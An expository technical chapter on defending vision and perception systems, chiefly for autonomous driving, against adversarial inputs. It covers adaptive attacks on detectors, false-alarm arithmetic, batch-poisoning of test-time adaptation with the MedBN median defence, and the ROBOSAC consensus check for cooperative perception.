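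Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). They wrote a new loss for each detector that rewarded inputs for both getting a wrong label from the classifier and being scored as clean by the detector. Some of the detectors relied on accidents of the test data. For example, one worked on handwritten digits because the attacks changed border pixels that are almost always black in clean images.

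Borji's study repeats this result for feature distance, but with an unusual attack that changes an image by at least a given amount while preserving the classifier's original, correct label. In the main test, the typical change to a pixel value was 0.22 of its range, about seven times the 8/255 limit. Five volunteers recognised about 9% of images changed this much, compared with 85% of clean ones, yet the classifier remained almost fully confident.

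When the attack didn't account for the detector, the Mahalanobis distance flagged every one of these images. Borji then added the distance, multiplied by a small weight λ, to the attack's loss. With λ = 0.001, detection fell from 100% to 0% and every image still kept its label. A second detector, fitted to other images, also detected none of them, so the attacker didn't need to know the detector's exact parameters. When Borji put JPEG compression in front of the classifier and approximated the compression's gradient, 99% of the images from the basic attack kept their label.

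Since the label never changes, this experiment doesn't show that an attacker can cause a wrong label and evade the detector at the same time. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tested that directly with changes of at most 8/255. A simplified Mahalanobis detector that ignores correlations accepted all the successful attacks on CIFAR-10 and at least 97% on two other datasets. Its AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.55%, which means the attacked images almost always scored as more normal than the clean ones.

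The consistency detectors performed better, but they were tested against weaker adaptive attacks. When Klingner and colleagues added edge consistency to the attacker's objective, detection at attack strength 8 on KITTI rose only from 74% to 77%. They conclude that causing errors and keeping the edges consistent are conflicting goals. The attack's optimisation may also have failed, since its objective used smooth class probabilities while the detector used the final class of each pixel.

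The adaptive attack by Chen and colleagues made the two models agree more. Average consistency was 0.10 when the attack targeted only the object detector, 0.34 when it targeted both models, and 0.52 when it also rewarded similar outputs. The AUC fell steadily as the weight on similarity rose, but was still 95% at the greatest weight. Chen and colleagues think the attack loss could be improved. Judging by the accuracies they report, the consistency figures come from a different pair of models than the 99.9%.

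### Training against the attacker, and testing batches

Vashagh and Razavi-Far's own detector accounts for adaptive attacks from the start. They leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, which begins as a copy of the classifier. The training images fool the classifier, are difficult for the verifier, and imitate the wrong class's "signature", a pattern of internal activations typical of clean images in that class. The anomaly score is 1 minus the probability that the verifier gives to the classifier's label. If the classifier answers "cat" and the verifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.3, the score is 0.7.

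All the reported attacks are adaptive. Against successful PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, the verifier had an AUC of 79.1% and detected 38.8% of them at a 5% false-alarm rate. With the per-class thresholds applied in use, 57% of the attacks passed. Two other attacks with the same 8/255 per-pixel limit did about equally well. An attack that limited the total size of the change instead of the change to each pixel passed 96% of the time, so the protection depends heavily on the kind of perturbation used in training.

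Adaptive training accounts for nearly all the benefit. In one comparison, removing it lowered the AUC from 81.7% to 1.0%. The signatures made detection slightly worse. A verifier trained without them had an AUC of 83.2% and let 51% of the attacks through, though it was less accurate on clean images.

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests a batch of images against a reference set of clean ones. It compares how widely the features in each set are spread and how each image's features react to added random noise. To set the threshold, it pools the two sets, splits the pool at random many times and recomputes the difference each time. It raises an alarm if the real difference is larger than 95% of the random ones. This limits false alarms to 5% of batches if clean batches come from the same distribution as the reference set.

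On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 4/255, the test flagged every batch of ten PGD images. Under an adaptive attack, it flagged 81.8% of batches of ten and 99.8% of batches of 20. The detection rate of the spread measure alone fell from 100% to 18.6% for batches of ten, so combining measures matters. Every image in these batches was an attack. When only 10 of the 50 images in a batch were ordinary PGD attacks, the test flagged 35% of batches. An alarm also does not identify which images were attacked. Ten consecutive video frames of one street resemble each other more than ten random reference images do, so the limit on false alarms may not hold for video.

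| Detector | Measure | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature distance, Borji (label unchanged) | Detection at 5% false alarms | 100% | 0% |
| Edge consistency, Klingner and colleagues (KITTI, strength 8) | Detection at 5% false alarms | 74% | 77% |
| Object consistency, Chen and colleagues | AUC | 99.9% (best pairs) | 95% |
| Trained verifier, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (CIFAR-10) | Detection at 5% false alarms | Not reported | 38.8% |
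| Batch test, Zhou and colleagues (10 images) | Batches flagged at 5% false alarms | 100% | 81.8% |

The rows use different data, attack strengths and measures, so the table can't be used to rank the detectors. The verifier's low figure may be the most informative, because its designers attacked it with several methods and checked that nearly all the attacks fooled the classifier.

### From a detector to a classifier

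Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a detector robust to changes of size ε can be converted into a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2, although that classifier may be too slow to use. This result can be used to judge claims about a detector's robustness without running an attack.

Suppose a classifier with a detector is robust at distance ε on a clean image x with the label "stop". It accepts x and labels it "stop", and it either rejects every image within ε of x or labels it "stop". The new classifier receives an image x′ and works as follows:

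1. Search all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts.
2. Output the label of that image.

If an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to produce x′, the search always succeeds, because x itself is within ε/2 of x′ and the detector accepts x. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, and the detector has accepted it, so its label must be "stop". The new classifier therefore labels x′ correctly.

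The search makes it slow. With ε/2 = 8/255, each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17 possibilities, which gives about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images to check.

Suppose a paper reports 95% detection and 5% false alarms on CIFAR-10 for all attacks up to 16/255, with a classifier that is 93% accurate. False alarms and undetected attacks each account for at most 5% of images, so the classifier and detector together are robust on at least 93 − 5 − 5 = 83% of images. By the argument above, this implies a classifier with 83% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best ResNet18 in the comparison by Hou and colleagues reached 52.6% under AutoAttack at that distance. The paper's attacks were probably too weak, though it could contain a large advance in robust classification that it does not mention. Tramèr found that most of the published detectors he examined implied classifiers far better than any known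 at the time.

The verifier passes this check. On CIFAR-10 the classifier was about 93% accurate and 57% of successful attacks at 8/255 got past the verifier, so at most about 40% of images were protected. The implied classifier would have about 40% robust accuracy at 4/255. This is believable, because ordinary adversarial training already achieves 42% at 8/255 in the comparison by Hou and colleagues, but it also means the verifier offers less protection than adversarial training. The verifier does better on clean images, where the system keeps the original classifier's 93% accuracy and rejects about 5.5% of inputs, while the adversarially trained network is only 81% accurate.

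The argument does not rule out good detectors, because a very slow robust classifier might exist even if nobody can build a fast one. It also does not cover Borji's attack, which leaves the label correct, or a test that needs a whole batch of images.

### The cost of false alarms

Even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose it detects 95% of attacked frames, raises false alarms on 5% of clean ones, and an attacker changes one frame in 10,000. In a million frames, 100 are attacked, and 95 of those trigger an alarm. The other 999,900 frames produce 49,995 false alarms, so only about 0.2% of the 50,090 alarms are real.

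Raising the detection rate hardly helps. Even if the detector caught all 100 attacked frames, only 0.2% of its alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one clean frame in 10,500. At 30 frames per second, that is one false alarm about every six minutes instead of three every two seconds.

Lowering the false-alarm rate usually lowers the detection rate too. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far reduced the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1%, the verifier's detection rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 38.8% to 21.5%. An AUC doesn't show this tradeoff because it averages over all thresholds, including many that no one could use.

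A detector's usefulness also depends on how common attacks are. The place-recognition detector that Malone and colleagues simulated caught only 75% of attacks and raised false alarms on 25% of clean queries, but it was still useful because the robot faced attacks constantly. At the unsafe speed, where an attacker changed 70% of the queries, 87.5% of alarms would be real. At the safe speed, where the attacker changed 10%, only 25% of alarms would be real.

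Combining frames can help, because a sticker or a compromised camera usually affects many frames in a row. If errors were independent, the probability of five consecutive false alarms would be 0.05⁵, or about one in three million, while the detector would still flag five attacked frames in a row 77% of the time. Real false alarms are not independent, because a reflection that triggers the detector in one frame will probably trigger it in the next, so a designer has to measure how often such runs occur on recorded drives.

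### Setting the threshold

Designers set the threshold for most of these detectors using only clean images. To allow 5% false alarms, they score a set of clean images and choose the threshold that would flag 5% of them. These images must be separate from the ones used to fit the detector. One detector in Borji's study seemed to resist the adaptive attack when he set its threshold on the fitting data, but its true false-alarm rate was 77%.

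Verifying a very low false-alarm rate requires a lot of data. If a detector raises no false alarms on n independent clean frames, the designer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. Confirming a rate below 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 independent frames without a false alarm, and neighbouring video frames are not independent. Setting a separate threshold for each class leaves less data for each threshold. Vashagh and Razavi-Far use a common threshold when a class has fewer than 20 calibration images, but even with 20 images, the 95th percentile depends on only one or two of them.

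Kantaros and colleagues also use attacked images to choose their threshold. They plot the detection rate against the false-alarm rate and pick the point closest to perfect detection with no false alarms. This treats missed attacks and false alarms as equally serious and ignores how rare attacks are, so it will usually allow too many false alarms for a camera that runs all day.

Detection thresholds become outdated. New weather or a new camera can trigger alarms when there is no attack, and replacing the classifier changes the features that many detectors use. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) keeps the main part of an old detector and trains a small adapter to convert the new classifier's features. This worked better overall than training a new detector, but a new one remained competitive when very little data was available.

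### After a rejection

A car cannot brake hard at every alarm when so many are false. A sensible first response is mild and reversible, such as ignoring the frame and predicting the positions of known objects from earlier frames. At 60 km/h, a car moves 0.56 metres between frames, so losing one frame has little effect. After a second of rejected frames, it has moved 17 metres, almost the 20-metre braking distance at that speed in the LiDAR tests by Sato and colleagues. Repeated alarms therefore require a stronger response, such as relying on other sensors, slowing down or stopping.

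The system should treat a rejected frame as missing information, not as an empty road. If an attacker alters a frame to hide a pedestrian, discarding that frame still leaves the pedestrian undetected. The planning software therefore needs a warning that the camera is currently unreliable, as Klingner and colleagues suggest. In the road test by Chen and colleagues, the system logged the alert but did not pass it to the driving software, so the test does not show whether the car would have responded safely.

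An alarm can also start a slower defence. PatchCleanser needed up to 106 classifications in the stop-sign example. If it runs only on flagged frames, and 5% of clean frames are flagged, it adds about five classifications per clean frame on average. But its proof then covers only flagged frames, so an attacker who evades the detector also avoids PatchCleanser. For systems without a deadline, such as services that check uploaded pictures, Zhou and colleagues suggest sending suspicious batches to a person.

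An attacker can deliberately trigger any response the system has to an alarm, and causing an alarm is usually easier than avoiding one. If three alarms in a row stop the car, a poster that reliably sets off the detector will stop every car that passes. The designer should therefore test whether the fallback stays safe during a prolonged alarm, and whether several vehicles can use it at once without blocking the road.

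## Filtering while a model adapts to shifted inputs

Fog can trigger an input filter as reliably as an attacker's poster can. The designer set the filter's threshold using clear images, and every foggy frame differs from them, so a strict filter discards the images the system needs to adapt to fog. The model could instead learn from the images it receives, but then anyone who supplies some of those images can influence how it classifies the others.

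### How often filters reject shifted images

Researchers usually measure the effects of shift with two benchmarks that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. CIFAR-10-C contains the CIFAR-10 test images under 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. ImageNet-C does the same for ImageNet. The corruptions don't change the correct labels.

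*Laws of Learning Dynamics and the Core of Learners* (2026) tested a committee of 16 classifiers on CIFAR-10-C. The committee rejects an image when its members disagree too much. The disagreement threshold was set so that accepted images reached 95% accuracy on a mix of clean and attacked images. The last column of the table can be calculated approximately from the other three.

| Severity | Accuracy on all images | Images rejected | Accuracy on accepted images | Rejected images with a correct label |
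|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.7% | 35.1% | 99.0% | about 76% |
| 3 | 84.2% | 49.9% | 97.7% | about 71% |
| 5 | 69.7% | 67.9% | 93.6% | about 58% |

Even at the highest severity, the committee had labelled more than half of the rejected images correctly. Shift does not explain all of these rejections, because even a looser threshold rejected 12% of clean images. At severity 1, the disagreement score separated corrupted from clean images with an AUC of only 59%, so many of the mildly corrupted images would probably have been rejected even without corruption.

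Whether a rejection counts as a mistake depends on the filter's purpose. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) distinguishes new-class detection, which should accept every shifted image of a known class, from failure detection, which should accept only the images that the model classifies correctly. The committee was wrong every time it rejected a CIFAR-10-C image if judged as a new-class detector, but right about 42% of the time at severity 5 if judged as a failure detector.

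Detectors of adversarial images can tolerate mild shifts. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) set such a detector to a 5% false-alarm rate on clean images, then added random noise and kept only the images whose predicted label did not change. The detector flagged 4.5% of these images with noise of up to 8/255, and 17.5% with noise of up to 32/255. At a stricter setting, the false-alarm rate rose proportionally more, from 1% on clean images to 12.4% at 32/255. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports 96.4% accuracy under Gaussian noise, the only one of the 15 corruptions for which it gives figures.

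Designers can reduce these false alarms by including harmless shifts when they build the detector. *Spatial-Frequency Discriminability for Revealing Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) greatly reduced false alarms on noisy and compressed images by adding such images to the training set with the label "clean". For the batch test by Zhou and colleagues, resetting the thresholds was enough. Its two measures originally flagged 7.8% and 9.8% of batches from CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of photographs in the same ten classes. With the thresholds reset to flag 1% of those batches, the measures still detected 99.6% and 99.9% of PGD batches at 4/255.

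Novelty detectors, which flag images from classes absent from the training data, are more fragile. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that methods with nearly perfect scores did much worse once the test included shifted images of known classes. In *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), even the least affected detector's AUC on ImageNet fell from 72.9% to 66.2%.

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, applied all 15 corruptions at severity 5 to both known and unknown classes. Detectors that rely on stored training statistics, as the Mahalanobis distance does, fell to an AUC of about 50%, no better than guessing. Lee and colleagues therefore update the reference points as conditions change. Their method keeps two running averages of features, one for known and one for unknown classes. If an image lies at distance d₁ from the known average and d₂ from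 the unknown one, its score is

1 − d₁/(d₁ + d₂).

With d₁ = 2 and d₂ = 6, the score is 0.75, so the image probably belongs to a known class. The method splits each batch into two groups by score, discards images unusually far from their group's average, and moves both averages towards the remaining images. Fog shifts both averages together, so the comparison stays useful. Under shift, the method's AUC was at least 9 points higher than any competing method's. Half the images in each batch came from unknown classes, which probably made the second average easier to track than it would be on a road where unknown objects are rare.

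### How a model adapts

Test-time adaptation changes the classifier itself while it is in use, without labels. The common methods work on batch normalisation layers, which rescale the output of each pattern detector in a convolutional network. For an output z, the layer computes

z′ = γ(z − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β.

μ and σ² are the mean and variance of that detector's outputs, γ and β are learned numbers, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. An ordinary network uses the μ and σ² it stored during training.

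The first step of adaptation replaces the stored μ and σ² with values computed from the incoming batch, over all images and all positions. Suppose a detector's outputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in clear weather, and fog halves every output and adds 2. An output of 1 becomes 2.5. If γ = 1 and β = 0, a layer using the stored statistics passes on 2.5 unchanged. The foggy batch has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the recomputed statistics give (2.5 − 2)/0.5 = 1, the value the later layers would receive in clear weather.

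The second step, introduced by a method called Tent, adjusts γ and β to make the predictions more confident. Tent measures uncertainty by the entropy of the class probabilities, which ranges from 0 when one class has all the probability to ln C when C classes share it equally. After each batch, it takes one gradient step that lowers the average entropy. In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) measured error rates on ImageNet-C at severity 3 of 47.8% with recomputed statistics alone and 45.5% with Tent.

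### Choosing which images to learn from

Tent works only if confident predictions are usually correct, as *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out. If the model is wrong about an image, lowering the entropy strengthens the error. Later methods therefore select which images to use in the second step. EATA drops images with high entropy and images that add little new information. SAR also filters by entropy, and favours parameter values where the loss is flat, so a misleading gradient does less damage.

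A common entropy threshold is 0.4 ln C, where C is the number of classes. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, this is 0.4 × 6.91 = 2.76. A prediction spread evenly over 15 classes passes with an entropy of 2.71, but one spread over 16 fails with 2.77. If one class leads and the other 999 share the rest equally, the leading class needs a probability of about 69% for the prediction to pass.

A confident error easily passes the filter because entropy doesn't depend on the true label. In an experiment by Brown and colleagues, a printed sticker made a classifier answer "toaster" with 99% confidence. That prediction's entropy is at most 0.13, far below the threshold of 2.76. The filter would therefore select the image, and the update would make "toaster" more likely.

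Ordinary shifts also produce confident errors. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that an entropy-based filter selected 28% of the test images from PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, but "only 15%" had correct predictions. The share of selected images with wrong predictions was therefore 46% if the 15% refers to all test images, or 85% if it refers to the selected ones.

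DeYO adds a check on whether the prediction depends on the object's shape. It cuts the image into squares, shuffles them and compares the probability of the predicted class before and after, as *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) describes. If the probability of "dog" falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the drop of 0.6 suggests that the model used the dog's shape. If it falls only to 0.85, the model probably relied on texture or background, and DeYO leaves the image out of the update. This check was not designed for attacks. If shuffling cuts up an adversarial sticker and destroys its effect, the probability would fall sharply and the image would pass.

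Entropy filters also discard useful images. *POEM* (2025) compared groups of images in the same entropy range and found that the accuracy of their predicted labels differed, so no entropy threshold could separate them. POEM recovers reliable images that EATA and DeYO leave unused. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* also recovers discarded images, by checking how predictions change under two transformations. ReCAP replaces the entropy of a single image with a measure of confidence over a region around it.

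Designers also have to choose which model's confidence the filter uses. *Stabilizing Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation via Primary-Auxiliary Filtering and Knowledge-Integrated Prediction* (2025) found that filters based on the original model wrongly excluded many images of known classes after a shift. Using the adapting model as its own filter worked well for the first 300 batches, but its errors could then affect later filtering. A slowly updated average of the adapting model filtered more steadily.

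Labels give a more direct check where they are available. *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) keeps a memory of labelled images and uses it only for uncertain (high-entropy) predictions, so it does not correct confident errors. It corrects an uncertain prediction if the two nearest labelled images have the same label and both lie close to the new image.

Entropy works better for choosing among altered copies of one image. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) tested this with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Keeping the 10% of copies with the lowest entropy gave the highest accuracy, and selecting by entropy worked better than selecting by the probability of the top class. The copies all come from the same image, so low entropy mostly identifies crops that still show the object.

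### Malicious images in the batch

An ordinary classifier handles each image separately, so one person's upload cannot affect another's result. During adaptation, however, a malicious image changes the batch mean μ and variance σ², which changes the features of every other image in the batch.

Wu and colleagues assumed a white-box attacker who also sees the other images in the batch. The attacker chooses a victim image and a false label for it. Without changing the victim image, the attacker uses PGD to optimise the pixels of the malicious images until the adapted model gives the victim that label. The attacker ignores the update of γ and β, and so needn't know which adaptation method is in use.

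With batches of 200 images on ImageNet-C, ten malicious images changed the victim's label to the one the attacker chose in 92.8% to 99.5% of trials, depending on the adaptation method. Five malicious images succeeded in 57.9% to 80.8%. The attack needed more images on CIFAR-10-C, where 40 succeeded in 82.9% to 92.8% of trials. When the attacker's goal was to cause as many errors as possible, 20 malicious images raised the error rate on the other ImageNet-C images from 47.8% to 79.0%.

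The malicious images can look harmless. On ImageNet-C, 32 malicious images with changes of at most 8/255 per pixel were enough for a success rate near 100%. Wu and colleagues also optimised artificial snow and hid 20 images containing it among ordinary snowy ones, and this attack succeeded in 64% to 68% of trials. The hardest requirement for an attacker is probably knowing the whole batch, because a service that processes uploads from many people would rarely let an attacker see the other images in advance.

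Filters like those in EATA and SAR do little against this attack because they select images for the update of γ and β after the layers have computed μ and σ² from the entire batch. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) confirmed this in *MedBN* on CIFAR-10-C, with 40 malicious images in 200. The attack succeeded 72.4% of the time against Tent, 75.1% against a version of EATA and 77.4% against SAR.

The filters also failed to remove the malicious images from the update. These images tended to have low entropy. They made up 20% of the batch and still at least 15% of the images that passed. SAR steers the model toward flat regions to guard against large gradients, but the malicious images produced small ones.

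### Replacing the batch mean with the median

MedBN replaces the mean μ in the batch normalization layer with the median of the outputs. It leaves the rest of the adaptation method unchanged, so it needs no extra training.

Suppose each of 200 images contributes one value, and 160 of the values are clean and 40 are malicious. If each malicious value lies c above the clean mean, the batch mean shifts by 40c/200 = 0.2c, which grows without limit as c increases. The median is roughly the 100th smallest value. If all 40 malicious values lie above it, it is also the 100th smallest of the 160 clean values, which is their 62.5th percentile. If the clean values are Gaussian, that is 0.32 standard deviations above their mean, however large c is. In a real layer, each image contributes values at many positions, but the malicious share is still 20%.

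Park and colleagues tested MedBN on three benchmarks with 200 images per batch. The table shows results for adaptation that only recomputes the statistics, with the ordinary mean first and MedBN second. CIFAR-100-C applies the same corruptions to a dataset with 100 classes.

| Benchmark | Malicious images | Success of targeted attack | Error under general attack | Error without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
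| CIFAR-10-C | 40 | 83.9% → 19.2% | 31.0% → 22.3% | 14.9% → 15.2% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40 | 91.8% → 2.8% | 59.8% → 48.6% | 40.1% → 40.8% |
| ImageNet-C | 20 | 97.8% → 0.4% | 81.5% → 69.7% | 66.6% → 69.6% |

On ImageNet-C, the general attack had almost no effect on MedBN, but using the median lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. The main results may overstate the protection, because the median passes a gradient only through its middle value, which gives PGD little information for building an attack. Park and colleagues also ran a separate adaptive attack.

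MedBN computes the variance as the mean squared distance from the median, so an attacker can still inflate it. Suppose the clean values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the 40 malicious values are all 10. Normalization should leave a clean value of 1 unchanged. With ordinary batch statistics, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 4.1, so the 1 becomes (1 − 2)/4.1 = −0.24. With MedBN, the median is 0.32 and the spread around it is 4.4, so the 1 becomes (1 − 0.32)/4.4 = 0.15. This result has the right sign, which matters because many networks set negative values to zero after this layer, but it is much too small. Park and colleagues also tried a median-based measure of spread. It defended strongly but reduced accuracy substantially, so they kept the mean.

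Another defence mixes the batch statistics with the stored ones, which the attacker cannot change:

μ̄ = τμ_stored + (1 − τ)μ_batch.

Wu and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet-C began to fall only when τ exceeded 0.6. At τ = 0.6, the attacker's shift shrinks from 0.2c to 0.08c, but it still has no upper bound. Combined with an adversarially trained network, this setting reduced the success rate of an attack with 20 malicious images to about 20%. Wu and colleagues also used only the stored statistics in the last few layers, where the attack caused the largest shifts. When Park and colleagues tested both measures together on an ordinary network, the attack succeeded 32.2% of the time on ImageNet-C. Adding MedBN reduced this to 1.1%.

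### Larger malicious shares and smaller batches

The limit on the median's shift grows as the malicious share approaches one half. The table lists the calculated shift next to the success rates that Park and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10-C.

| Malicious images in 200 | Shift of the mean | Largest shift of the median | Attack success, mean | Attack success, MedBN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05c | 0.07 | 21.6% | 7.1% |
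| 20 | 0.10c | 0.14 | 42.0% | 10.3% |
| 40 | 0.20c | 0.32 | 84.0% | 19.2% |
| 60 | 0.30c | 0.57 | 96.7% | 26.8% |
| 80 | 0.40c | 0.97 | 99.5% | 38.3% |

With more than 100 malicious images, the attacker can set the median to any value. A service that groups uploads into batches is vulnerable to this if one person can submit through many accounts. When a malicious majority is possible, falling back on the stored statistics is safer, but the model then no longer adapts.

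As with any coordinate-wise median, small shifts add up across a layer's detectors. If an attacker could move the medians of 256 detectors by 0.32 each, the total shift would be 0.32 × √256 = 5.1.

MedBN is somewhat weaker with small batches. When about 20% of the images were malicious, the attack's success rate stayed between 18% and 21% for batches of 32 to 200 and rose to 29% for batches of 16. A batch of 16 contains only about three malicious images, so one more or fewer changes the malicious share considerably.

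Park and colleagues also tested batches of three street scenes, one of them malicious, on a network that labels every pixel. The attack changed a chosen pixel's label in 69.2% of trials with the mean and in none with MedBN. Without an attack, MedBN lowered the overlap between predicted and true regions from 25.4% to 24.2%. Both scores are low, so the network already performed poorly on the shifted images. A batch of one frame has no clean images to offset a malicious one, though a small patch may still leave most positions within the frame clean.

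### Changing classes and slow attacks

Batch statistics depend on what the images show as well as on the weather. Suppose a detector outputs 2 for images with pedestrians and 0 for all others. In a batch taken outside a school, where every image has a pedestrian, the mean is 2 and the layer subtracts it, so the signal for pedestrians disappears. The median can change more abruptly than the mean. If the share of images with pedestrians rises from 49% to 51%, the mean moves from 0.98 to 1.02, while the median jumps from 0 to 2. Some methods correct for uneven classes in the second step. DELTA, for example, gives dominant classes less weight in the update.

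Averaging over many batches makes the statistics steadier. One such method starts from the stored mean and updates it after each batch as

μ̂ₜ = 0.8μ̂ₜ₋₁ + 0.2μₜ.

A single attacked batch then moves the mean by 0.2 × 0.2c = 0.04c. In tests with one attacked batch on CIFAR-10-C, this reduced the attack's success rate from 83.9% to 18.2%, about as much as MedBN did. Using both reduced it to 8.7%.

But the running average also retains part of the shift from earlier batches. If an attacker pushes in the same direction in every batch, the shift after k batches is 0.2c(1 − 0.8ᵏ), which is 0.13c after five batches and 0.18c after ten. Park and colleagues attacked every batch in one series of tests, but each targeted attack had a new victim, so the shifts did not necessarily add up. For the method that only recomputes the statistics, the success rate barely changed (83.9% and 84.0%), as expected,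 since the method keeps nothing from earlier batches. That does not explain why its error rate under the general attack rose from 31.0% to 35.3%.

Changes to γ and β also persist after the malicious images have gone. A designer can restore the original values at regular intervals, which limits how long an attacker's influence lasts but discards what the model has learned about the fog. The designer can also cap how far the running statistics may move from the stored ones, setting the cap at the largest shift measured on recorded drives in bad weather. An attacker could still push the statistics up to the cap, so the designer should test the model's accuracy at that limit.

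## Discarding false messages from other vehicles

In cooperative perception, nearby vehicles exchange what their sensors pick up so each can detect objects hidden from its view. A car waiting behind a lorry could learn from an oncoming car that a cyclist is about to cross. Cryptographic signatures show who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. But they don't help when an attacker controls a vehicle with valid credentials, as *GCP* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out, so the receiving vehicle has to judge the message's contents.

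Here the filter accepts or rejects whole messages, and the vehicle always has one it can normally trust, its own. This has let researchers use RANSAC in a deep network almost unchanged, and others have since attacked the resulting method repeatedly.

### Combining features from several vehicles

Vehicles could send each other raw sensor data, finished detections, or features. Wang, Muller and colleagues (2025), in *From Threat to Trust*, put a single raw LiDAR frame at 4 MB, which is too much for the available radio bandwidth. Finished detections are small, but they leave out evidence that was too weak for one vehicle to act on. Most recent systems therefore share features. Each vehicle runs the first layers of a network on its own LiDAR scan to produce a top-down grid of the scene, with a feature vector in each cell. The receiver shifts and rotates the incoming grids to align them with its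 own, then merges them cell by cell, a step called fusion. The network's remaining layers turn the merged grid into boxes around objects.

The simplest fusion method takes the mean of the vehicles' messages. With six vehicles, its breakdown point is one in six, meaning that one attacker can move the mean by any amount. Limiting how far the attacker may change each value helps only a little, because small changes to many feature values add up, as they do with pixels. If the attacker may change each number in a message by up to 0.5, the mean over six vehicles moves by at most 0.083. In the system Tao and colleagues tested, each grid cell has 512 numbers. As a simplification, assume that the confidence that a cell contains a car depends on a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights of size 0.05. The attacker can then change the sum by 512 × 0.083 × 0.05 = 2.1. If the network converts the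 sum to a probability with the logistic function, this can lower a 90% confidence to 52%.

### ROBOSAC

Fang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Among Us*, proposed a defence called ROBOSAC, short for robust collaborative sample consensus. For each frame, the vehicle does the following:

1. Detect objects using only its own features.
2. Draw s partners at random, fuse their features with its own, and detect objects again.
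3. Pair up the boxes from the two results and measure how much they differ.
4. If the difference is below a threshold, output the fused result and stop. Otherwise draw again.
5. After N failed trials, output its own detections.

ROBOSAC compares each sampled subset of partners with the vehicle's own detections, so attackers don't automatically succeed by outnumbering the honest partners. RANSAC, by contrast, can fail when enough outliers agree with one another. With four attackers among five partners, 21 trials give ROBOSAC a 99% chance of drawing the honest one. In the experiments, the vehicle always found a partner it agreed with within 21 trials.

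Fang and colleagues tested the method on 100 frames from a simulated crossroads with six vehicles, one of which received messages from the other five. One of those five was an attacker using PGD or a similar method, and the receiving vehicle looked for three honest partners. The score is average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. At IoU 0.5, a box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together.

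| What the vehicle used | AP at IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|
| All five messages, no defence | 39.7 |
| Its own sensors only | 63.5 |
| ROBOSAC, one trial | 69.8 |
| ROBOSAC, up to seven trials | 77.3 |
| Three partners known to be honest | 78.0 |
| Five honest partners | 81.3 |

Cooperating without a defense was much worse than not cooperating. ROBOSAC recovered nearly all the benefit of cooperating with three honest partners, and most of the remaining gap came from using three partners instead of all the honest ones.

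ROBOSAC also needs no examples of the attack. Adversarial training against PGD gave an AP of 75.6 under PGD but only 43.2 under C&W, while ROBOSAC scored 77.9 under PGD and 74.5 under C&W.

### How many trials it takes

The RANSAC formula gives the number of trials, with partners in place of point matches. If a fifth of the partners are attackers, a random subset of three contains no attackers with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. A 99% chance of drawing at least one such subset then requires ln 0.01 / ln 0.488 = 6.4 trials, rounded up to seven.

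The approximation in this formula matters with so few partners. Five partners form ten subsets of three, and only four of them exclude the attacker, so the true probability of drawing a clean subset is 0.4. A 99% chance of drawing at least one requires ten trials (ln 0.01 / ln 0.6 = 9.02, rounded up). Most RANSAC programs make the same error with small sets of matches.

| Trials allowed | Chance by the formula | Exact chance | Measured success |
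|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 40% | 45% |
| 3 | 88% | 78% | 77% |
| 5 | 97% | 92% | 96% |
| 7 | 99% | 97% | 100% |

The measured rates for one and three trials are closer to the exact figures, while those for five and seven are closer to the formula. A hundred frames are too few to tell from this table alone which is more accurate. The difference is clearer in harder cases. When the vehicle wanted all four honest partners, the formula gave nine trials as enough for a 99% chance, but the exact chance is 87% and the measured rate was 89%. With two attackers and a subset of three, the formula gave 19 trials as enough, but the exact chance and the measured rate were both 86%.

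A failed search does little harm because the vehicle falls back on its own detections. With one trial, 45% of frames should score about 78.0 and the other 55% about 63.5. The expected average is therefore 70.0, close to the measured 69.8.

The vehicle also has to finish checking the messages before the next frame arrives. On the graphics card Fang and colleagues used, detection took 17 milliseconds with the vehicle's own features and 27 with fused ones. Seven trials take about 206 milliseconds, slightly more than the 200 between frames at their sensor's rate of five per second, and ten take 287. The average was under three trials, so the vehicle usually finishes early. If its partners stay the same, it can find the attackers once and ignore them afterwards, which raised the speed from 14.2 to 36.8 frames per second.

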